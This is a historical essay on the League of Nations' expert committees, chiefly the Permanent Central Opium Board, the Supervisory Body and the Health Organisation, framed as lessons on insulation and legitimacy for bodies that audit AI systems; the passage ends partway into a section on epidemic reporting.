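# What Interwar Expert International Bodies Teach About Insulated AI Safety Agencies

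## The League of Nations' expert bodies and the case for insulation

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations, the first global organization for managing relations between states, at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919. The League, which operated from 1920 to 1946, failed to prevent a second world war, but it also built up several dozen standing committees on subjects such as narcotic drugs, epidemics, public finance and colonial rule. On most of them, members served as individuals and took no orders from a government. The committees' record bears on whether experts can run a body that politics cannot reach, and whether the people and states it binds will still accept it. Governments now face that question again with the bodies that test and audit the most capable AI systems.

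### How the League fitted together

The League's founding treaty was the Covenant, 26 articles that formed part of the Treaty of Versailles. Its opening articles, reproduced in UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations*, set up three organs. Every member state had one vote in the Assembly. The Council was much smaller. The great powers (at first Britain, France, Italy and Japan) had permanent seats on it, and the Assembly chose four other members from time to time. The Secretariat was the permanent staff in Geneva, under a Secretary-General. Its officials did not represent their countries, which was a new idea. Sarah Wambaugh, an American writer on the League, credited them in 1923 with a "scientific detachment which is novel in international affairs".

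The expert committees were attached to this structure. The League used the name "technical organizations" for its standing bodies on economics and finance, on health, and on communications and transit. The term is also used more loosely for its other expert bodies.

The League's unanimity rule limited what its expert committees could achieve. Under Article 5, the Council and the Assembly could decide matters of substance only if every member represented at the meeting agreed. Procedural matters, which included appointing committees "to investigate particular matters," needed only a majority. So the League could start an inquiry much more easily than it could act on the findings. Article 4 made action harder still, because any member state with a special interest in a question could sit on the Council while it discussed that question. Except under the separate rules for disputes, that state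 could block the decision with its vote. A government criticized in a committee's report could therefore help decide how the Council responded to the report.

A state could also raise the sovereignty objection against the League, claiming that an international body has no right to decide, inspect or advise on something that belongs to a state. Article 15, on disputes between members, gave this objection a legal form. If one party claimed that a dispute arose from a matter "solely within the domestic jurisdiction" of that party, the Council decided whether international law supported the claim. If it did, the Council had to report as much and recommend nothing. But Article 15 covered only disputes. A government that wanted to keep an expert committee out of its affairs usually had no such test to pass, and could just decline to cooperate.

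The drafters were so sure the United States would join that Article 5 gave its President the job of calling the first meetings, but the Senate rejected the treaty. The Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* quotes a clause from the separate peace the United States made with Germany in August 1921. Under that clause, the United States was not bound by the Covenant or by any action of the League, the Council or the Assembly. The League therefore had no authority over the United States, to which much of Europe owed money.

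The American government stayed off the League's Council, but Americans could sit on its committees as individuals, and they took part mainly through the expert bodies. *The League of Nations* (Maiolo and Robson, 2025) puts the gifts of private American organizations, chiefly the Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, at between $5.5 and $6.5 million for League bodies, with another $10 million for educational and research work. The committees were more useful because they could draw on people and money that the political organs could not reach, but some of their money came from donors who answered to no member state.

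### Inside an expert committee

In its last year the League of Nations (1945) published a guide to its about forty surviving committees. Resolutions of the Council or the Assembly had created most of them. The Covenant provided for two, and international conventions (treaties on a particular subject) provided for two more.

A typical committee began with a Council or Assembly resolution that set its subject. The Council then picked the members, usually for three years, and the Secretariat supplied staff. The members investigated and sent their findings and proposals to the Council or, less often, the Assembly, where decisions required unanimity. The Council could shelve the report. If the Council endorsed it, the result was normally a recommendation, which each government could ignore.

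Most members sat "in an individual capacity", meaning that they did not answer to their own governments. Other committees were made up of government representatives. In these, the government, in the guide's words, gives the delegate "his instructions and replaces him as and when it sees fit". The League's permanent commission on military, naval and air questions worked that way, with each state on the Council sending its own officers.

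Even a member who took no instructions could owe the seat to a foreign ministry. Governments, sitting as the Council, still chose the members, and nationality still counted. For the committee on communications and transit, the Assembly selected the states, and the Council appointed a national of each in agreement with that state's government. Each power with a permanent Council seat was entitled to have one of its nationals on the committee. Governments also appointed the "experts" on another body, which studied help for destitute foreigners.

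Independence mattered to these committees because they could do little more than give advice, and the value of that advice depended on who seemed to be giving it. Suppose a delegate from a country that manufactures morphine reports that his country's output is reasonable. Other governments will discount the report, even if it is true, because they know he could lose his post for writing anything else. If he cannot lose it, they have some reason to listen, so protecting his post helps the report's readers as well as him.

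### Five features of insulation

Insulation means rules that stop people with a stake in a body's decisions from directing its members, dismissing them or withholding their funds. The League's arrangements suggest at least five kinds of insulation, and a body with more of one kind did not always have more of the others.

The first question is who appoints the members, and from what pool. Where the Council made the appointments, nothing in the procedure stopped Council members from trading seats. One of the two drug-control bodies had a cleverer design. Four separate institutions each appointed one of its four members, so no single institution could pack it.

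A government that cannot choose a member may still be able to remove one. The League's auditor had the best protection against removal described in the guide. He served for five years, and the Council could remove him only if the Supervisory Commission, a committee of individuals that oversaw the League's finances, proposed it and stated its reasons. Few of the expert committees had such explicit protection. A three-year term that the Council may choose not to renew also lets governments quietly drop an inconvenient member when the term ends.

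Money was the League's weak point. Member states paid its expenses in shares fixed by the Assembly, but some did not pay, and in 1934 the Assembly had to set up a special committee to negotiate settlements of old arrears. The members of the body that worked out each state's share at first served as individuals, but the League later turned it into a committee of government representatives. The guide gives no reason, but the committee's work affected how much each government owed, which may explain the change. Private money also came with conditions, some of them minor. When John D. Rockefeller Jr. endowed the League's library, he gained the right to propose one of the three people who approved its investments.

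An expert body needs its own access to information if it is to know more than governments choose to tell it. The drug-control body with four appointing institutions could ask a government to explain its estimate of how much of a drug the country needed, except for drugs the government wanted for its own purposes. It could also make an estimate for a country that sent none. The commission on colonial mandates relied mainly on annual reports by the powers it supervised.

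The remaining feature is the power to act, which the committees generally lacked, since their role was to investigate and propose. Only the bodies that rested on conventions could take some decisions themselves, and the League did not regard these as, "properly speaking", its own committees. Their authority came from the states that had signed the convention, which is a firmer basis than a Council resolution.

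Information and power are on the list, although strictly they do not protect anyone, because a body can be independent and still have nothing important to decide. The auditor, for example, was almost impossible to dismiss, but his remit was limited to the League's accounts.

### Capture, and two kinds of legitimacy

Insulation is a defence against capture, in which a body serves the government, industry, funder or profession it should be independent of. A tariff committee that always finds for the exporters who supplied its members is captured, even if nobody has broken a rule or taken a bribe. Outsiders often have to judge from appearances. When Sultan al-Jaber, the head of Abu Dhabi's national oil company, presided over the 2023 United Nations climate conference, people distrusted the arrangement before they had seen any decisions. Jan Eijking, an Oxford researcher who studies experts in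 international organizations, mentions the case in Changing Global Orders' *Beyond ‘Following the Experts’* as one of several events that damaged the standing of such organizations.

A body can be free of capture and still lack legitimacy, meaning here that those under its authority accept that authority as binding. In *Tales of Function and Form*, the political scientist Jens Steffek (2011) draws on Fritz Scharpf's 1970 distinction between input and output legitimacy. A body has input legitimacy when those affected accept it because they had a say in it. A small state that lost a vote in the Assembly on admitting a new member, for example, had still cast a vote. Output legitimacy comes from the quality of a body's work. Hardly anyone has voted for the Universal Postal Union, which has coordinated mail between countries since 1874, but people accept it because their letters arrive.

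Every rule that stops a government from instructing a committee member also removes a channel through which that government, and perhaps its voters, had a say. An insulated body therefore gives up some input legitimacy and relies more on its results to justify its authority. In the League's case, this loss was smaller than it sounds for most people under colonial rule, who had no voice in the Assembly to begin with, and it is hard to measure for others.

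The bet is also harder to win than the postal example suggests. Steffek points out that people can rarely see a distant organization's output for themselves. Someone has to connect a change in their lives to an office in Geneva and persuade them that the connection is real.

### The functionalist case

The functionalists, who wanted international organizations to follow the shape of practical tasks, made the fullest argument for that bet. Their ideas came from an older tradition of "technocratic internationalism", the belief that scientists, lawyers and administrators should manage international relations in place of politicians and diplomats. Steffek's *International Organization as Technocratic Utopia* (2021) traces this tradition through four phases. Pioneers developed it between 1815 and the First World War, and a utopian phase, which included the League's committees, followed between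 the wars. From the 1940s to the 1960s it was the standard way to build international institutions, and since the 1970s it has been disintegrating, though parts of it survive. Some League officials shared the belief. Raymond Fosdick, an American lawyer who served in the League's first Secretariat, expected in 1919 that its duties would "inevitably be more non-political than political", according to E-International Relations' *The Technocratic Legacies of International Organisations*.

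David Mitrany (1888–1975), a Romanian-born scholar who studied at the London School of Economics, became the best-known functionalist. In a 1933 book on international government, he argued that institutions exist to meet people's needs: "the State is for the people and not the people for the State". Because many needs cross borders, he thought national planning alone would fail. He thought grand treaties would also fall short, because they treat states as equals on paper while great powers do as they like. If a treaty relies on sanctions, they hurt small countries and those with a long border with the offender most. Mitrany proposed giving each task to a separate body whose membership, reach and powers follow from the task. States would only have to let each body do its particular job well, without surrendering their sovereignty all at once, and by doing those jobs the bodies would gain an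 authority that a treaty cannot confer by declaration.

The functionalist argument is better than its reputation for dry optimism suggests, and part of its appeal is its modesty. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), Mitrany even denied having a theory: "I represent an anxiety." Technical bodies could also be more open than diplomacy. Small states joined the telegraph and postal unions of the nineteenth century and later used that experience to gain entry to the League.

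The argument for insulation needs a mechanism that would lead experts to a different result from the one their governments would have negotiated. Arthur Salter, a British official, supplied one. He had worked on the Allied Maritime Transport Council, which shared out scarce shipping among the western Allies in the First World War, and he went on to head the League's economic and financial section. In a 1921 book he described how some twenty committees of specialists had stayed in continuous contact and discussed policy before their governments had settled on positions. By the time a minister might have announced a national interest, the specialists already had an answer, and questions came up for decision "on their merits".

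Salter's evidence has two difficulties. The first is that the Allies had a common enemy whose submarines were sinking their ships, and Salter himself thought the urgency had helped. The second, which matters more for insulation, is that his specialists were not insulated. They came from the national ministries that would carry out the agreements, which was why the agreements held. Salter wrote that the design had "practically destroyed the distinction between the advisory and the executive". *Experiments in international administration* (2015), a study of Salter's thought, describes his model as expert cooperation in advisory bodies with direct ties to national ministries. So one of the founding examples of expert international government got its authority from closeness to governments, and a committee of independent individuals has to find another source of influence.

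Functionalists wrote plans for institutions, addressed to other members of the elite, and Steffek concedes that nobody can now establish how far ordinary citizens found the promised benefits convincing. Paul Reinsch, an American political scientist who surveyed more than thirty of the early international unions, thought that such organizations could work only where nations already saw their interests as aligned. If he was right, expert bodies may work best on problems where nations already see a shared interest, which are the problems that least require such bodies.

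### The case against calling it technical

Critics reply that "technical" was never a neutral description. The bluntest recent version of this argument is a short book by the historians Joseph Maiolo and Laura Robson. They argue that the League existed to secure control over the world's resources, weapons and populations for its leading powers, among which they include the United States, and that it succeeded. In their account, expertise helped it do so. Once the League had moved questions of labour, migration, raw materials and debt into the realm of what they call "incontestable forms of technical expertise", anyone who objected could be dismissed as ignorant, and empire came to look like administration.

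Even a reader who does not accept the whole indictment can accept a narrower version, that whoever decides a question is technical also decides who may argue about it. Eijking's example is the international commission of engineers that studied the Suez Canal in 1855. The commission brought real knowledge of engineering and geology to the project, but it also drew attention away from who owned the land and who would be sovereign over it, and left both questions unresolved. This could have happened even if the engineers were right about everything. Jackson and O'Malley (2018), in *Rocking on its Hinges?*, make a similar point in passing when they describe the League's work on health and development as "technical" but "still eminently political". The United Nations took over much of that work, and many of the people who did it.

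One of the functionalists, Pitman Potter, an American political scientist who taught in Geneva in the 1930s, had conceded the critics' premise that no subject is technical by nature. He held that every question has both technical and political sides, that the difference lies in the method people use on it, and that states decide which questions to hand over for scientific treatment. Potter wanted states to hand over more of them, since diplomats handled them so badly. Critics object that the states making that decision in 1920 were mostly empires. The two sides disagree less about what expertise is than about whether the alternative, open political bargaining, would have treated weak states and colonized peoples any better.

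The claim about the League's purpose is harder to sustain than the claim about its effects. Other historians read the League differently. Patricia Clavin, who has written on its economic work, credits it with an exchange of information that widened what governments could later agree on. Susan Pedersen has argued that publicity about the mandates helped to undermine empire, against the League's own intentions, an argument Maiolo and Robson reject outright. The strong form of their thesis also has some trouble explaining why the great powers, if expert committees served them so reliably, kept nearly all of those committees advisory and held on to a veto over their reports. The powers may only have been cautious, or they may have been unsure what independent people would write.

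Ernst Haas, an American political scientist who reworked Mitrany's ideas in the 1950s and 1960s, sought a middle position. He wanted governance with experts, whereas Mitrany had wanted governance by experts. Haas's position leaves open who prevails when experts and governments disagree, and the rival readings of the League differ on what happens in those cases. If Mitrany was right, a committee that did useful work should have gained authority over time and kept some of it when its findings offended a powerful state. If the critics are right, the committee should have lost its independence at about the point where a great power's interests were threatened.

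## Drug control: the Permanent Central Opium Board and the Supervisory Body

The League's drug-control experts had more formal power than any of its other experts. They could publish a figure for how much morphine a country needed without that country's consent, and they could oblige other governments to stop selling to it. Treaties signed in 1925 and 1931 gave them these powers. Both treaties made up for the weaknesses of an earlier committee, whose members represented governments, several of which profited from opium.

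### A committee with opium revenue

In the Hague Opium Convention of 1912, states promised to confine morphine, heroin and cocaine to medical use. Each state decided for itself how much medical use required, and no international body checked. The League took over supervision of the convention, and in 1920 its first Assembly created the Advisory Committee on Traffic in Opium and Other Dangerous Drugs, known as the Opium Advisory Committee, to help the Council supervise it.

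The committee's first members were delegates of Britain, China, France, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal and Siam. Renborg (1964) points out that all of these countries except China had state monopolies that sold opium to smokers in the Far East. Bertil Renborg was a Swedish official who ran the League's drug service from 1939 to 1946, and his history is mostly a tribute to his colleagues. One of them, the Dutch delegate W. G. van Wettum, had once headed the monopoly in the Netherlands Indies.

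Private campaigners accused the committee of moving too slowly and being too lenient with the monopolies. The most vocal was A. E. Blanco, a former Chinese customs official who ran an information bureau in Geneva on American donations and usually issued his press releases just before the committee met. The delegates answered that a sudden ban would drive smokers to smugglers, and that there was nowhere to treat the smokers. They may have been right, but their governments also earned money while the ban was delayed.

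The committee's staff in the Secretariat compared countries' import and export figures and traced the drugs to government-licensed factories, mostly in western and central Europe. They calculated that at least 100 tons of narcotics had left these factories for unknown destinations between 1925 and 1929, an average of at least 20 tons a year. Steinig (1968), in *The international system of narcotics control*, puts the world's legitimate need in those years at about 39 tons a year, so traffickers were getting more than half as much as medicine required.

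### The 1925 Convention and an independent board

The League called a conference in Geneva in 1924–25 to deal with the problem. The American delegation, under Congressman Stephen Porter, had instructions to sign only an agreement that limited both raw materials and manufactured drugs to the world's medical needs. When the conference refused, the Americans walked out. The Chinese delegation soon followed, having failed to get an agreement to end opium smoking.

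Renborg writes in *International Control of Narcotics*, an article from the 1950s, that the majority rejected the proposal because it was not on the agenda. But Steinig quotes the terms on which the League had called the conference, and they include limits on the manufacture of morphine, heroin and cocaine. The agenda may have been a fair objection to the American plan for raw opium, which went beyond production for export, but it looks more like an excuse for rejecting the limits on manufactured drugs.

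After the two most demanding delegations left, the conference settled for controlling trade. To get a license to export drugs, an exporter had to show its government a certificate from the buyer's government approving the purchase. Governments also had to report their drug statistics, and the convention created the Permanent Central Board, later known as the Permanent Central Opium Board, to examine them.

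If the Advisory Committee had done this work, its members would have been judging their own governments' trade and that of their competitors. The drafters wanted people who understood the producing, manufacturing and consuming countries without representing them. Article 19, printed in HM Stationery Office's *International Convention relating to Dangerous Drugs* (1928), called for eight people who "by their technical competence, impartiality and disinterestedness, will command general confidence". They could hold no office that put them in "direct dependence on their Governments". They served five-year terms and could be reappointed, and the convention gave nobody the power to dismiss them mid-term. The Council appointed them, but the United States and Germany, which were not then League members, could each name one person to take part in the choice. The Board nominated its own staff, subject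 to the Council's approval.

These rules, at least as people first read them, excluded serving officials but did not cover a member's past career. Leonard Lyall, the Board's president, had spent 41 years in the Chinese customs service. When Renborg applied to be the Board's secretary, Lyall asked him whether the Chinese government could cope with opium in China. Renborg said it could if it really made up its mind to. The answer displeased Lyall, and the job went to "another old China hand", as Renborg puts it. Renborg was a disappointed candidate, but his story shows a kind of dependence that rules about government office would not prevent. Experts who had all learned about opium in the same foreign-run service might share its view of the Chinese without being instructed to.

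Members received expenses but no pay. A sub-committee of the 1925 conference had warned that first-class people would not give the necessary time without high pay. Renborg mentions that members sometimes missed sessions of the Board, perhaps because the largely statistical work did not interest them enough.

The Board's main power came from Article 24. If drugs seemed to be piling up in a country, or the country was in danger of becoming a centre of the illicit traffic, the Board could ask its government for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Board could alert the Council and all the parties and recommend that they stop exporting drugs to that country. Such a decision needed the votes of five of the eight members, even if some were absent. Article 26 let the Board take the same steps against a country that had not signed the convention.

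A government could attend the Board's meeting on its case and take the matter to the Council. If the Board was divided, it had to report the minority's views too. An exporting government that did not want to follow the Board's recommendation could go to the Council or tell the Board it would not comply. These rights gave the Board some input legitimacy, although its members answered to no government.

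Other articles restricted the Board further. Governments sent it estimates of their future imports but were not bound by them. The Board could not comment on drugs a government bought for its own purposes. It also could not question the figures for opium smoking unless it found illicit international dealings on an appreciable scale. The convention therefore kept the new experts away from the monopolies that had damaged the old committee's reputation.

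### The 1931 Convention

Under the import certificate system, a country could still buy far more drugs than its patients needed, as long as its government approved. In September 1929, after the Secretariat had published evidence of the leakage, the Assembly told the Advisory Committee to draft a scheme to limit manufacture directly.

The committee proposed dividing world production by quota among the countries that already made drugs. Most delegates at the 1931 Geneva conference rejected the draft because it would have given those countries a virtual monopoly. Sir Malcolm Delevingne, the British Home Office official who had done most to build the system, was so offended that he stopped cooperating and held up *The Times* in front of him during meetings in protest. The committee may have meant well, since quotas are a simple way to limit output, but the proposal is still the clearest sign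 of capture in its record. The committee included delegates of the manufacturing states, and the plan it designed to restrain the industry was a cartel.

Gaston Bourgois of France and the Japanese delegation wrote a replacement almost overnight. It tied world output to medical needs and left open which countries would supply them. Somebody independent now had to check each country's statement of its needs. Some members of the Advisory Committee, who had already objected to creating yet another body, wanted the Board to do it. Their opponents replied that the conference had no authority to add a different kind of task to a Board set up by an earlier treaty, and that the Board might not include enough doctors. They also thought the people who set a country's limit should not judge whether it had kept to it. They won, and the conference created the Supervisory Body. It had four members, one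 each from the Advisory Committee, the Board, the League's Health Committee and an older international health office in Paris.

The convention did not require the Supervisory Body's members to be independent of governments. Henri Carrière, director of the Swiss federal health service, signed the treaty for Switzerland and later served on the Body. The Body's protection from government influence came from the split appointments and an expectation that members would act as experts.

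The system had four steps, which the US State Department's *Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs* (1931) sets out in full:

1. By 1 August each government told the Board how much of each drug it would need in the following year (Articles 2 and 5). The figure for use at home had to rest solely on medical and scientific needs (Article 4), and the government had to explain how it had arrived at it.
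2. The Supervisory Body examined the estimates and could ask for more detail, but it could change a figure only if the government agreed. If a government sent nothing, the Body made the estimate itself, whether or not that country had joined the convention. By 1 November it sent all the estimates, with any comments, to governments everywhere.
3. The estimates then set limits on what each country could manufacture (Articles 6 and 7) and import (Article 12).
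4. During the year the Board compared the trade returns with the estimates. If a country had received too much, the Board had to notify all the parties, and they had to stop authorizing exports to it until the year ended (Article 14).

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. Country A makes morphine, uses some of it in medicine and turns a larger amount into codeine, a milder drug.

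| Morphine in country A | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Medical use | 100 |
| Conversion into codeine | 200 |
| Raising stocks from 40 to 50 | 10 |
| **Total of the estimates** | **310** |
| Plus orders from abroad | 60 |
| Minus imports | 30 |
| **Most it may manufacture** | **340** |

The import limit is the total of the estimates, plus exports, minus what the country manufactures. For country A this is 310 + 60 − 340, or 30 kilograms, which matches what it bought.

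Country B has no drug factory. It belongs to the 1925 Convention but not to the 1931 one, and it sends no estimate, so the Supervisory Body sets one for it at 20 kilograms. By the end of September, one exporting country has sold it 12 kilograms and another has sold it 11. Neither exporter has gone over 20, and neither knows about the other's sales. The Board receives both exporters' returns, finds that the total is 23 kilograms and notifies the parties, which may not approve any more exports to country B that year. Country B can reopen the trade by sending a supplementary estimate. If it wants 2 more kilograms, it must ask for 5, because the request has to cover the 3 it has already received over its estimate. An exporting government can also make an exception if it thinks a shipment is essential in the interests of humanity or for treating the sick.

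If country B had stayed out of both conventions, exporters would have faced a stricter rule. Before approving an order of 5 kilograms or more, a government had to ask the Board whether the order would take the buyer over its estimate. If the Board said yes, the government could not approve the excess.

### How much power the experts really had

The 1931 scheme answered the sovereignty objection by placing a duty on the exporting countries that joined. A country outside the convention could ignore the Supervisory Body's estimate of its drug needs, but the member countries that sold it drugs had agreed to respect that estimate. As long as nearly all exporters were members, the scheme could limit the imports of a country that had never consented to it, though that country could always replace the Body's estimate with its own.

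Governments that did send estimates made the final decision about their own medical needs. If the Supervisory Body thought a figure was too high, it could only publish its correspondence with the government and add its own remarks. Renborg says this was usually enough, and that the Body persuaded governments to lower many estimates they had padded for safety. As its former secretary, he knew the correspondence well, but he also had an interest in concluding that the system worked.

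The halt to exports was stronger, because it depended on a calculation rather than anyone's opinion. If the Board found under Article 14 that a country was over its limit, the parties had to stop exporting to it, with no appeal to the Council, whereas governments could refuse the Board's recommendations under the 1925 Convention. The Assembly reported in 1934 that the embargo, "so far from remaining a dead letter", had been used several times in the past year. In practice the Board used some discretion. When the excess was small and looked like a clerical error, it wrote to the government and suggested a supplementary estimate.

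The embargo's worst flaw was its timing. Trade returns came in quarterly, up to four weeks after the quarter ended, so the Board saw the October to December figures only in the new year, when it could no longer halt the previous year's exports. In 1946 and 1947, when these rules were still in force, about 60 per cent of the excess imports fell in the last quarter.

Article 11, a less famous clause, went further than the embargo. If a company began to sell a new drug derived from opium or coca, the League's Health Committee decided whether it was addictive. If the committee decided it was, every party had to control the drug, without a vote or a new treaty. Under this clause experts made rules for governments, but only on a narrow question of pharmacology that few governments wanted to dispute.

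### Where the supply went

To come into force, the 1931 Convention needed 25 members, with at least four from a named group of eight powers that included Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. It came into force on 9 July 1933, according to the United Nations' *Convention for limiting the Manufacture and regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs* (1931). Four days later, the Council would have had to consider how to proceed without enough members. Its limits applied from January 1934. Other countries kept joining through the decade, and by 1950 almost every country belonged to at least one of the two conventions.

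Licensed factories' output of morphine, heroin and cocaine fell sharply in the years after the 1925 Convention took effect in 1928. Within a few years of the 1931 Convention, world manufacture was close to medical needs and sometimes fell below them, so countries had to draw on their stocks. According to Steinig, who had worked in the League's drug section, large leaks from licensed factories had ended by 1936.

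The illicit trade adapted in stages. After 1928 some western European manufacturers moved their whole business to a southern European country, which Renborg does not name, where nobody controlled what they did with the drugs. In the first half of 1930 that country exported more than two tons of morphine and more than four of heroin, none of which appeared in the statistics of legitimate imports. At that rate it was sending traffickers drugs equal to nearly a third of the world's yearly medical needs. The exports became known because the country's representatives cited them at a meeting in London to support a request for a manufacturing quota.

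The Advisory Committee summoned the country to a public meeting, where it severely rebuked the foreign minister. The government cancelled the licences at once and joined the conventions. The committee later did the same with two other southern European countries. In this case, at least, government delegates got results by publicly embarrassing another government, which complicates any simple preference for independent experts. The country may well have taken a rebuke from its trading partners' governments more seriously than a letter from eight private individuals.

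Traffickers then turned to secret factories. Governments discovered 54 of them between 1929 and 1936, including 16 in 1934 and 17 in 1935, the first two years of the manufacturing limits. Police may have been looking harder, and most of the factories were small laboratories with simple equipment. But many were in or near places where opium was plentiful, and the conventions did not limit how much opium could be grown. The League had a draft treaty to limit it nearly ready in 1939, when war stopped the work.

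Drugs also came from territory under Japanese control, especially in Manchuria and northern China, where the estimates system had little effect. Japan's factory for smoking opium in Formosa (now Taiwan) produced crude morphine as a by-product, and a protocol to the convention exempted those stocks from the limits, provided they went only to licensed refineries and only as the refineries needed them. Renborg's history lists Formosa and the Japanese-held Kwantung territory among nine places that still had opium monopolies in 1939, but it does not cover illicit drugs from Japanese-held land. Japan could look exemplary on paper, since it seems to be the only government that ever kept its manufacture of a drug, heroin, exactly to the limit.

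### A success, according to those who ran it

Renborg calls drug control "one of the most successful activities of the League" and says everyone had always recognized it as such. In 1934 the Assembly described the 1931 Convention as a bold idea without precedent in international law. The Council had asked in November 1932, before the convention was in force, for a study of whether a similar system could control the manufacture of arms. But much of the praise came from people who had built the system or worked for it.

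The strongest evidence for the boards is that drugs stopped leaking from licensed factories, which nobody seriously disputes. It is less clear how much the estimates contributed. Manufacture began to fall under the 1925 Convention, several years before there were any binding limits. Officials who administered both treaties came to think that the 1925 Convention's trade statistics had contributed most, and that the additional controls of 1931 were clumsy and often ineffective. Nearly every manufacturing country exceeded its limit for some drug every year, often only on paper. If a country's doctors used 110 kilograms of morphine instead of the estimated 100, and its factories made the extra 10, the 1931 Convention counted those 10 kilograms as excess manufacture and subtracted them from the next year's allowance, although patients had already used them.

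Whether the system succeeded also depends on its purpose. Its statistics measured licensed drugs and could not show whether fewer people were addicted. Renborg himself writes that addiction would have shrunk to a manageable medical and police problem if not for the illicit traffic, secret manufacture and unlimited raw materials. That is a large exception, because these were the main sources of supply once drugs had stopped leaking from the licensed factories.

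The most damaging criticism concerns the empires. The two conventions imposed close supervision on a factory in Switzerland but left the sale of smoking opium in colonial Asia to separate, weaker agreements. They also let a state exclude any or all of its colonies. This would be a good example for historians such as Maiolo and Robson, who argue that technical language made empire look like administration. Defenders can reply that the colonial powers would not have signed anything stricter, and that a treaty without Britain, France and the Netherlands could not have controlled the drug trade. This is probably true, but it means that the experts stayed independent partly because the treaties kept them away from the questions on which a great power would have fought them. Britain, France and the Netherlands promised to end legal opium smoking in their Asian colonies only towards the end of the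 Second World War, when Japan was occupying those colonies.

### The Americans, the war and the successor

The United States never joined the 1925 Convention after its walkout, but Americans still took part in the drug control bodies. An American had attended the Advisory Committee since January 1923 in an "unofficial and advisory capacity". In the 1930s this was Stuart Fuller of the State Department. He had no vote but became one of the committee's leading members, known for publicly criticizing negligent governments. Another American, Herbert May, sat on the Board.

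The Board's separate legal basis made it easier for the United States to participate. In September 1933 the League invited the American government to help choose the Board's members. The American government replied that the Council was acting for this purpose only as an electoral body, not as the Council of the League. The United States could therefore take part without accepting the League's authority. It also ratified the 1931 Convention, after reserving the right to apply stricter rules at home and declining to report its government's drug purchases separately.

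These connections helped part of the drug staff move from Geneva to Washington in 1940, when May and Harry Anslinger, the head of the US Bureau of Narcotics, used their influence to get them in. The Board and the Supervisory Body met in London. Governments on both sides of the war went on dealing with the League's drug officials, according to Renborg, and many kept their own controls going. Germany, Italy and Japan had all left the Advisory Committee by 1939, but leaving it did not release them from their treaty obligations. The bodies survived partly because they were independent and partly because two powerful governments protected them.

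When the League closed in 1946, a protocol gave the United Nations the right to appoint the Board, and a new commission of government representatives replaced the Advisory Committee. The commission's founders chose governments over individual experts because they thought government membership had contributed greatly to the old committee's success.

The old dispute about having two expert bodies resumed when the United Nations set out to replace all the drug treaties with one. Renborg warned that a merged body would be "both prosecutor and judge", since it would set a country's limits and then decide whether to punish the country for exceeding them. The Single Convention of 1961 nevertheless merged the Board and the Supervisory Body into the International Narcotics Control Board, which took over both the estimates and the embargo. The new board could also recommend that countries stop buying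 drugs from an offender, and call on a government to correct its own controls.

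## The League of Nations Health Organisation

Unlike the drug boards, the League of Nations Health Organisation, which developed alongside them in the early 1920s, had almost no treaty backing. Apart from its small part in deciding which drugs to control, it could not give governments orders or penalize a state that hid an epidemic. Yet governments sent it health figures that many of them thought too sensitive to show each other, and about thirty countries adopted its units for measuring medicines. They cooperated because they found the work useful. In the 1930s the organization took on subjects where people disagreed about what would be useful, and it lost some of its support.

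### Typhus and the Epidemic Commission

Poland recorded 231,000 cases of typhus in 1919. Body lice spread the disease, and millions of refugees and released prisoners were crossing the country after the First World War. The Red Cross societies tried to help and then admitted that the epidemic was beyond their means, as Anstead recounts in *The Maturation of the International Health Crisis Response* (2024). In April 1920 an international conference in London asked the League to act, and in June the League created an Epidemic Commission.

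The commission estimated that it needed £3.25 million. The League asked each country for a share based on its ability to pay and its risk of infection, which came to £579,000 for Germany and £260,000 for Britain. Denmark sent £5,000. Australia, New Zealand and Japan declined because they were far away. Britain and France promised £50,000 each if three other countries did the same, which produced a deadlock. Germany, the country in most danger, would pay only if its own experts could join the campaign, a condition the League rejected. The head of the commission resigned in July, frustrated by the lack of money. By September 1921 the League had sent the commission £126,000, about 4 per cent of the original request.

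Typhus was already declining in Poland when the commission's first supplies arrived in April 1921. Reported cases had fallen from 32,000 in January 1920 to 7,000 in January 1921. American food aid, the Polish government's own hospitals and delousing units, and the end of Poland's war with Soviet Russia probably did far more than the League to end the epidemic.

The commission had more success as a go-between. New infections kept arriving from Soviet Russia, which did not belong to the League. In September 1921 two of the commission's doctors, Norman White and Ludwik Rajchman, went there to inspect hospitals and talk to the health minister. White was a former sanitary commissioner of India. Rajchman was a Polish bacteriologist who had founded his country's institute of hygiene, and the League had just made him director of its health staff. The League then donated £3,500 worth of drugs, and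 the Soviet government sent health statistics to Geneva and began to negotiate with Poland about disease. *The Genealogy of WHO and UNICEF* (Macfadyen, 2014) identifies an agreement that Lenin's government made that year as the first formal permission for international staff to work inside a state.

### The rival office in Paris

Europe already had an international health office, the Office International d'Hygiène Publique in Paris, which governments had agreed to set up in 1907. It passed on information about disease and looked after the International Sanitary Convention, the treaty on how ports should treat ships that might carry infection. Its founders had not wanted the office itself to fight disease. Article 23 of the League's Covenant was vaguer and potentially much broader, committing members to "endeavour to take steps" to prevent and control disease.

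The obvious solution was to merge the two. *World Health* (1920), a magazine report from that August, described a plan for a League health office whose general committee would include countries that belonged to the Paris office but not to the League. The report presented the Assembly's adoption of the plan as certain and predicted little hostility from countries outside the League, because health was one of the "non-political aspects of life". But according to *International health work* (Borowy, 2011), neither France nor the United States would put the Paris office under the League, so the League had to build a separate institution.

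*Health of the World* (1924) gives the terms of the settlement the two bodies reached at the end of 1923. The Paris office kept its functions and its constitution. Its committee also became the advisory council of the League's Health Organisation and elected nine members of the League's Health Committee. The president of the Paris office had a seat on the Health Committee as well. The League Council appointed six members and could add up to four experts nominated by the Health Committee. The rival Paris office therefore supplied ten of the sixteen regular members, and half the committee even when all four expert seats were filled.

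This settlement limited what the League's health body could become, though it did give countries outside the League an indirect say. The main treaty in the body's field was still administered in Paris, so it had no rules of its own to administer, and it could hardly expand at the expense of the people who held most of the regular seats on its committee. The committee's members sat as experts, but several of them worked for national health services, which made them more like Arthur Salter's wartime shipping specialists than the independent members of the Opium Board. They met once or twice a year and left the daily work to Rajchman and a small staff.

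### How the epidemic reports worked

Port officials have a reason to hide a cholera outbreak, because other ports may quarantine their ships and the town would lose trade. But they also want to know at once when cholera breaks out anywhere else. The League could not punish a port for staying silent, so it had to make the exchange of reports useful enough that officials would admit their own outbreaks despite the risk to trade.

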